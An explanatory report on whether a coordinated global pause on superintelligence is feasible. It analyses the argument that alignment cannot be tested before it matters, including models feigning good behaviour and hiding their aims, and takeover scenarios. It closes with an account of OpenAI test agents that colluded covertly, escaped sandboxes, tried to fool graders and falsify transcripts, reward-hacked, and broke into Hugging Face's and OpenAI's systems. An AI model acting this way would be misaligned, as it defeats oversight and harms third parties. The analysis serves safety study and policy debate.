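# The feasibility of a coordinated global pause on superintelligence development

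## What a coordinated pause would stop, and why it is debated

A coordinated pause on superintelligence is a proposal for rival developers and governments to stop advancing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) together, with each side able to check that the others are following the rules. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and supporters of a pause want them to stop before they succeed, or at least to slow down.

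Most of the case for a pause rests on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the problem is unsolved and that no company has a clear method for training models to reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but people might be unable to correct a misaligned system that is smarter than they are. Some critics of a pause answer that AI is nowhere near that capable. Others accept the danger but expect that a pause would give the lead to whoever ignored the pause.

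### How developers make a frontier model, and where they could stop

A frontier model is at or near the highest capability level anyone has reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides frontier model development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers begin by collecting data, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, test the model, and train it again until it meets their specification. Much of the work on alignment happens at this stage.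 Developers then build the model into a system with filters, a chat window and tools such as web access. They deploy that system, often to their own staff before the public, and continue to monitor and update it.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a rough measure of scale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is an attractive basis for a legal limit because it is a single number and large runs need many chips. However, since early 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, so a rule that capped only pre-training would not limit those gains.

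A developer could pause at almost any stage, and two companies gave examples in 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, a short pause at the internal-use stage. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after a series of security incidents. Each company acted alone, so these were not coordinated pauses.

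Intervening at public release, the most visible stage, may be too late. The nonprofit evaluator METR raised this objection early, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which warns that an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while only staff were using it. The usual pre-deployment test, run just before public release, would not prevent this. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that if companies hold models back from the public but keep improving them internally, outsiders can no longer see what the technology can do.

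### Recursive self-improvement and the state of AI

Internal use matters more as AI takes over the work of making AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the phrase for the end point, a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and the company wrote that it had not reached this point. The concern for a pause is that if each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to find faults, and any they miss could pass to the successor.

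The evidence that this has begun comes largely from the companies' own figures. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, and more than 90% by November. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure activity better than progress. Anthropic conceded that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also tested whether its models could suggest a better next step than a human researcher, and they did so only about 20% of the time when the researcher's own choice had been good. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that all this code shows a helpful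 tool rather than "a great leap".

The abilities themselves are harder to dismiss. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure. In its first weeks of defensive use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, listed problems that need novel insight among those AI could not solve. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a major mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. By August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. People there and at its rivals still set the overall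 direction and decide what to train and release.

### The range of measures

People use the word "pause" for proposals that would stop quite different things. From strongest to weakest, the main ones are:

| Measure | What developers would have to stop | What would let them continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | All work towards superintelligence | Nothing |
| Halt until safety is shown | The same work | Convincing evidence that it is safe |
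| Halt triggered by test results | Work on a model that reaches a danger threshold | Safeguards that match the danger |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Advancing faster than the agreed speed | Work never stops, only slows |
| Required testing | Using or releasing a model without the tests | Completing or passing them |

A permanent ban has the simplest rule, but it leaves out much of what a pause is for. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls simply halting further progress "red-lighting". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, points out that a workable regime would probably also need to let alignment research continue during the halt and have a way of "green-lighting" further development once it is safe enough. Both requirements make an international deal harder. For example, a body that approved new models might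 need to see algorithms that companies and states guard closely.

A halt until safety is shown puts the burden of proof on developers. Scientists and public figures called for a prohibition of this kind in October 2025, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that takes the same approach. A test-triggered halt reverses the burden, since work continues until a test reveals a dangerous ability. Companies wrote this idea into "responsible scaling policies", which the essay *RSPs are pauses done right* defends because they restrict developers only when a model has abilities relevant to real harm. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for managing such risks, which remain largely voluntary.

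Pacing, or limiting the rate of progress, goes less far. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes slowing development in steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and says outright that training and technical progress would continue. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders have proposed a slightly different limit, a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as safeguards improve. Required testing is the mildest of the five measures. Anthropic asked for binding audits of frontier models in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An audit can delay a model, but it amounts to a pause only if somebody has the power to act on a bad result.

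### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 appeals

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to independent audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

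The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold in training compute. It stressed that the pause would not affect most AI research or products already on sale. As a precedent, it cited biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was probably right, but the short duration also limited what the pause could achieve, and the institute admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer.

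No pause followed. About seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported some movement on policy, mainly an executive order from President Biden, but none on a pause. Amodei has since argued that stopping in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. His argument applies more to alignment research than to the audit rules and public institutions that the letter also called for.

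The institute's next major appeal dropped the time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute defined superintelligence slightly more loosely than usual, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later reached 134,015.

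Signatories read the text differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings because it sets a condition for lifting the prohibition but leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarised a US poll, also released by the institute, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the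 5% who supported unregulated development, but opposing unregulated development is different from opposing a race.

In 2026 the companies themselves took up the subject. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said Elon Musk would never slow down. Sceptics also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. On 12 September the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis followed. The slower pace they asked for was much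 less than the signatories of 2023 or 2025 had wanted. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeal was otherwise an attempt at regulatory capture. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump.

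### Three questions that are easy to run together

The first is whether developers can find alignment problems before those problems matter. If they can, a halt triggered by test results might be enough, and stopping everyone in advance would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. If they cannot, a test result is a poor trigger, and the case is stronger for a halt that does not wait for one. There is reason to doubt that developers can find the problems in time. Pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

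Someone can be pessimistic about testing and still reject a pause because they think rivals would never agree to one, or would cheat. According to Anthropic, a credible agreement would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. In favour of feasibility, Carlsmith notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. But algorithms keep improving and are harder to police, so any chips that escape control can be used to train more capable AI over time.

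Even if every participant complied, a pause could be worse than the alternatives. It would delay medical and economic benefits. It could concentrate power in whichever body ran it, or cede ground to authoritarian states if some of them stayed outside. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the extra time would achieve. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start building the means to stop development, and to use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger. But he disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to all but abandon technical work and press for restraint instead.

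## The argument that alignment cannot be tested before it matters

The best-known case against relying on tests is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so the world should stop trying to build it. Much of the book explains why AI systems would acquire aims that nobody intended. For a pause, the important part is why developers would not find out in time. Broken into premises, it runs roughly like this:

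1. Past some level of capability, nobody can undo an alignment failure.
2. How AI systems behave below that level does not reliably predict how they will behave above it.
3. A capable misaligned system has reason to behave well until it gets there.
4. Developers cannot read a model's aims from its insides.
5. Competition leads developers to go ahead despite warnings.

If nobody can undo the failure, developers have to find any fatal flaw in advance. They could experiment on weaker systems, watch how a model behaves, or look inside it. Premises 2 to 4 are reasons to distrust each of those methods, while premise 5 is about people rather than machines.

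None of this requires AI to improve itself explosively. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that the AI in the disaster story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that the argument works without an intelligence explosion.

### Premise 1: nobody can undo the failure

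Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is the space probe. In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky (2026) stresses in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that the engineers had designed the lander to accept updates so that they could fix problems later, but this error destroyed their means of fixing it. A misaligned superintelligence would put people in the same position if it could stop them from switching it off or retraining it.

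The premise allows for many small, recoverable mistakes. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets one chance to succeed as a company before its money runs out. The premise does assume that an AI system could overpower everyone who might stop it, and that no other safeguard would be left. It would look false if people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could reliably contain systems much more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky replies that if containment failed, there would be no second attempt at that either. He is right, but this also makes the premise almost impossible to refute in advance, because a successful demonstration shows only that people can contain the system they tested.

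The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's most detailed critics, mostly accepts this premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks that by the time any AI could overpower people with exotic technology, earlier systems would either have killed them in more boring ways or have transformed research and development. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) doubts that a takeover would have to kill everyone, but neither his objection nor Christiano's implies that a takeover could be reversed.

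A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows where the point of no return is. The book's online supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, admits this and concludes that governments would have to stop essentially all AI research and development. There may not be a single such point. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that if developers hand safety work over to AI systems, several moments could count as the first critical attempt. Not knowing the threshold is a reason for caution at every step, but not a particular reason to think the next model will cross it.

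### Premise 2: weak systems do not predict strong ones

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before the probe would have entered orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

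Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are much worse off than NASA because they understand the inside of their systems far less well than NASA understood space. They also can't safely create the condition that matters most, an AI that could win. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Even if the person hasn't changed, the larger sum gives them different options, and they can tell whether it's a good time to steal.

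These analogies show that tests can fail to carry over, but not how often they do. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion of the book, gives the counterexample that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Dangerous and harmless conditions always differ, but they may be alike in the respects that matter. Yudkowsky's own first example also supports the other side, because Viking 1 had worked for six years on a planet its designers could not reproduce on Earth.

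Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Yudkowsky says he never made the second one. His side holds that present work is relevant but insufficient, so the two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn on weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones.

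Gradual progress is the main reason to expect that much of alignment can be tested before it matters. Christiano argues that developers will train each model as a modest step up from the last, so no alignment method will have to work across one enormous jump in capability. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in a review that Bensinger (2025) quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People would first learn to align or control a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next, and so on. MacAskill called it misguided to treat this gradual process as having little or no value.

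Yudkowsky answers that the German army entered France one battalion at a time in 1940, and the French still could not rebuild their defences between battalions. Small steps help only if people have time to learn from each one, and that time may be shrinking. MacAskill's own best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year. He gives a much larger jump a 10–20% chance. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, reports that Christiano put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30% in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer.

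Amodei is still hopeful about what researchers can learn from the models they have, which he calls an almost endless "gold mine of insight". But he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, which concedes more to Yudkowsky than it might seem to. If studying those models revealed so little about the models of 2026, studying the models of 2026 may reveal little about superintelligence. Amodei would presumably answer that today's models can act in the world, deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study the failures that matter. That is plausible for those failures but less convincing for a failure that appears only when a system has a real chance of seizing control.

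A record of correct predictions would be better evidence. If researchers predicted before each new generation of models which alignment methods would fail, and were consistently right over several large jumps in capability, premise 2 would look weak, although no record could include the final jump.

### Premise 3: misaligned systems have reason to behave

A model with aims its developers would reject may do best, for now, by giving them what they want. The training algorithm will change it if it misbehaves, so behaving well lets it keep its aims and its influence. Like Yudkowsky, Christiano expects that, past some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations will produce good behaviour in training.

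Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass an alignment test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.5%. But if a misaligned model understands what the testers want and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19%, and running similar tests won't help much if the model passes them all for the same reason.

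The premise assumes a system that has aims beyond its current task, understands its own situation and holds back until acting openly would work. Models that fall short on any of these will make visible mistakes, which can serve as warnings. Shlegeris expects that before superintelligence arrives, researchers will be much more used to seeing AI systems do unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. This has arguably started. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

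An AI system can also hide its aims more easily than its abilities. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems concealing how capable they are, but Christiano replies that developers constantly train for impressive results, which selects against models that hold back. Developers should therefore get some warning of dangerous abilities, even if they can't tell what a model would use them for.

Slips are unreliable warnings because they come from the models that are worst at hiding misalignment. If developers train away whatever they can see, they may get models that hide it better rather than models that are better aligned. Bensinger thinks companies mostly apply such shallow patches, citing safeguards that stopped working when users switched to Portuguese.

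Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have a hidden bad aim and then see whether a test finds it. Because they know the aim is there, a miss is unambiguous. Christiano says toy models of alignment failure are one reason ordinary trial and error can make progress, and that people can study AI that fakes good behaviour before it is powerful enough to be fatal. The results so far are discouraging, since Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard tests failed to tell such models from production ones. But developers would lack this kind of feedback if they could learn only from catastrophes. Catching a planted aim is weaker evidence than missing one, because an aim that develops by itself may be harder to find.

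The premise would look false if misaligned models kept revealing their misalignment as they became more capable. But a growing number of models recognise when they are being tested, which suggests the opposite. Christiano adds that solving deception would let people study other problems that they would otherwise not notice.

### Premise 4: developers cannot read a model's aims

Premise 3 would largely fail if developers could reliably read a model's aims from its internals, because they could then detect a model that behaved well for bad reasons. Developers have all of a model's weights, but these are just numbers, and nobody can yet reliably work out from them what the model is trying to do. Research on this problem is called interpretability.

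Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many observations and working recipes but could not say in advance which new recipes would work. He offers a politer comparison to early metallurgists, who made good alloys without understanding crystal structure. The comparison fits current AI development fairly well. But the argument also depends on a forecast about a young field, that researchers won't learn to interpret models before it matters.

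Christiano agreed in 2022 that interpretability was hard and that many people were too optimistic about it. But he objected to Yudkowsky's confidence, which he thought came from general intuitions and little knowledge of current research. He also thought it was useful that researchers had set standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, because a clear standard lets them tell whether they are getting closer.

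To refute the premise, someone would have to find planted aims from a model's internals alone, without knowing whether there were any to find. The method would also have to keep working on larger models and on models with a reason to hide their aims. Partial success would help, but not enough. In the example above, a method that caught half of all misaligned models and never raised a false alarm would lower the remaining 19% risk to about 11%, which is still too high to justify building something that could kill everyone.

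### Help from weaker AI

Much of the critics' optimism comes from the hope that AI systems too weak to be dangerous will do a large part of the alignment work. Christiano expects these systems to suggest ideas, find flaws and propose fixes well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they should also greatly speed up work on alignment. People could check the results themselves, because in virtually every field it's much easier to check a solution than to come up with one.

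Yudkowsky and Soares reply that you can't trust such an AI before you have solved alignment. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* objects that people already trust one another in some situations and not in others, and could do the same with AI. It suggests that the book's reasoning may come from an earlier MIRI paper, which argued that an AI capable and goal-directed enough to do the work would also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe if misaligned. The crux is whether an AI can be useful enough to do the work without being dangerous. Current models already do a lot of research at AI companies and haven't tried to take over, which suggests that AI can be useful to some degree without being dangerous. It is much less clear whether models can solve alignment before they become dangerous.

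Checking may be harder here than Christiano implies. A mathematician can verify a proof without trusting its author, but developers can't verify a new alignment method without a test of whether the resulting model is aligned, and they don't have one. They could check many intermediate results, such as whether a tool finds aims planted in a model, but they'd still need a reason to believe that the tool works on aims nobody planted.

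Time is the other constraint. One commenter on Shlegeris's review described the plan as going from alchemy to a first-attempt moon landing in about three years, and judged it "only moderately crazy". AI that speeds up alignment research also speeds up everything else in AI. Carlsmith, who strongly favours automating alignment research, also argues that the time available still matters even if AI systems do all of that research.

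### Premise 5: competition

Failure usually forces engineers to improve, because customers won't buy a bridge that falls down. But Christiano fears that nothing will force AI companies to solve alignment until it's too late, because they can probably build valuable products without solving it. He also doesn't expect a "fire alarm" that convinces everybody. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence.

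The commentator Mowshowitz (2025) admires Yudkowsky and Soares's book but considers it overconfident. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he responds to the critic Clara Collier, who argued that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. He replies that even "slow" progress is now so fast that there is effectively only one chance. He agrees that people are getting many clear warnings beforehand, but says they are ignoring them. Governments might behave no better than companies. Yudkowsky and Soares think a state is most likely to cheat on a ban if it sees superintelligence as a strategic asset.

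The premise would look false if developers gave up a substantial advantage because of a warning. The short, separate pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are some evidence against it, since both companies changed their plans over safety. But a six-week delay gives up little of a lead, and neither pause bound anyone else.

Carlsmith replies more hopefully that the incentive to race may depend on what each side expects the other to do. A country that thinks its rival will race has a strong reason to race too. If it thinks the rival will hold back, it may prefer to do the same, because a catastrophe caused by its own AI would be just as bad as one caused by its rival's. On this view, a warning could change both sides' behaviour if both believed it, but a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would not have this reason to stop.

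### Whether tests fail or people ignore them

Premises 1 to 4 support the technical claim that no test now available could show a superintelligence to be safe, while premise 5 supports the social claim that companies and governments won't act on test results. People easily confuse the two because either problem could lead to a misaligned system that nobody stops, but they need different remedies.

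If alignment cannot be tested before it matters, a halt triggered by bad test results would fail even with honest companies and a powerful regulator. An effective halt would have to start without waiting for a bad result and end only when developers have a better kind of evidence. It doesn't follow that such a halt is feasible, or that MIRI's draft treaty is the right way to get one.

If only the social claim is true, somebody outside the company must be able to see the test results and stop the work. A binding halt triggered by test results could then be enough. Measures such as embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access to a company) mostly address this social problem. Evaluators can report results that a company would rather keep quiet, but they cannot report problems that nobody knows how to detect.

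Yudkowsky holds both claims. Christiano leans towards the social one, and thinks the lack of forced feedback makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem less. Shlegeris thinks the technical case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a gap. He has considerable sympathy for the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would be fatal. But to conclude that doom is certain, the book also has to show that nothing that changes before superintelligence is built will matter, and Shlegeris says it offers almost no argument for this. By then powerful AI might have been around for years, and researchers might have far more experience with it. Mowshowitz complains that Shlegeris doesn't say what would be different. Shlegeris does name several differences, though his review doesn't show that they would be enough.

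Shlegeris would endorse a weaker claim, that it's unclear whether humanity will survive and that developers are not on track to have justified confidence in the safety of powerful AI. For policy, this claim may be nearly as important. Bensinger asks whether you would put your family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high, from 1% to 40%, and that he supports many measures to reduce it, including ways to slow down. He rejects the idea that only a global moratorium would make a real difference. He's right that a large risk doesn't imply that only one remedy would work, but even the middle of his range would be intolerable in any other industry. Carlsmith argues that AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which is far more than anyone now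 requires of them.

### What the extra time would have to produce

A pause that produces no better tests or methods only postpones the danger. When it ended, developers would face the same odds as before, or worse odds if chips had accumulated in the meantime. Bensinger makes a related point against gradual progress, that alchemists with ten years are only slightly more likely to make gold than alchemists with one. A short pause would likewise help only slightly. People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore have reason to want a halt of decades, as he and Soares do, while Amodei's hope for an extra year or two makes sense only if researchers can learn a great deal from present models.

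*How hard a problem is alignment* estimates the remaining work by comparing person-years of effort, and judges AI safety harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It puts the field at 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time, so it recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. The percentages are guesses, but combining faster growth with more time is sensible, because a pause with few people working on the problem would have to last much longer to achieve the same result.

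To do this work during a pause, researchers would need access to existing frontier models and enough chips to run experiments on them. They wouldn't necessarily need a more capable model, at least at first. They could plant hidden aims in current models and have colleagues who don't know those aims try to find them. They could also use existing generations of models to check whether a method developed on one works on the next.

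Yudkowsky could fairly object that even excellent test results would come from systems that were unable to take over. No pause can remove that objection, so the parties would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. They would do better to decide this before the pause begins, because during it every developer will have a commercial reason to call the existing tests good enough.

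## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, and each was supposed to be working alone on a separate exercise, with no internet access and no way to contact the others.

Two detailed accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, the logs of what each agent wrote and did.

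### The task

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. Some of the exercises are impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI found 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another.

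About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The incident happened during internal testing and did not involve public release or everyday use by staff.

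Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But all the sandboxes could access one internal service, a store from which agents could install software packages.

### How the attack developed

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It created a folder and named it with a request for help. Others answered in the same way, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. About 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

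The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had also found a way onto the internet through the store, and some had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

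The agents organised this work on a large scale, with one sending out hundreds of assignments. Some tried to swap the target software for an easier version, while others looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own results, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have got as far, even with much more time.

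The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Most of the agents hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed on the internet. The next day agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's software, which let them read private files and then run commands on its servers. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than 90% joined in.

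Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged that this would manipulate a real person. No agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

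### How it ended, and the damage

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know who was responsible.

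OpenAI also did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a computing cluster. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used stolen key material that earlier agents had left in the store. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its side, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection.

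The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Dubach (2026), summarising Hugging Face's findings, adds that they reached five customer datasets but that no unauthorised software change went out to users. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

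One agent held a key that would have let it delete running Hugging Face servers, but it decided not to delete them because of the "huge ethical risks". That is mildly encouraging about the model, but no company would want its safety to depend on an agent's judgment.

OpenAI shut down the experimental model and related models, restricted access to their weights, and paused some training. It is building sandboxes with fewer routes to the internet, and it now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

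### The signs before July

There were earlier signs of this behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access through the store to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

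A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. It also blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, then resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running by the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the crash did not know the board existed or understand what it meant, although some of their colleagues had known about it for more than a week.

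OpenAI also found signs in training, but only in retrospect. During one run that contributed to the experimental model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. It was a known problem across the industry, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents defied their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder.

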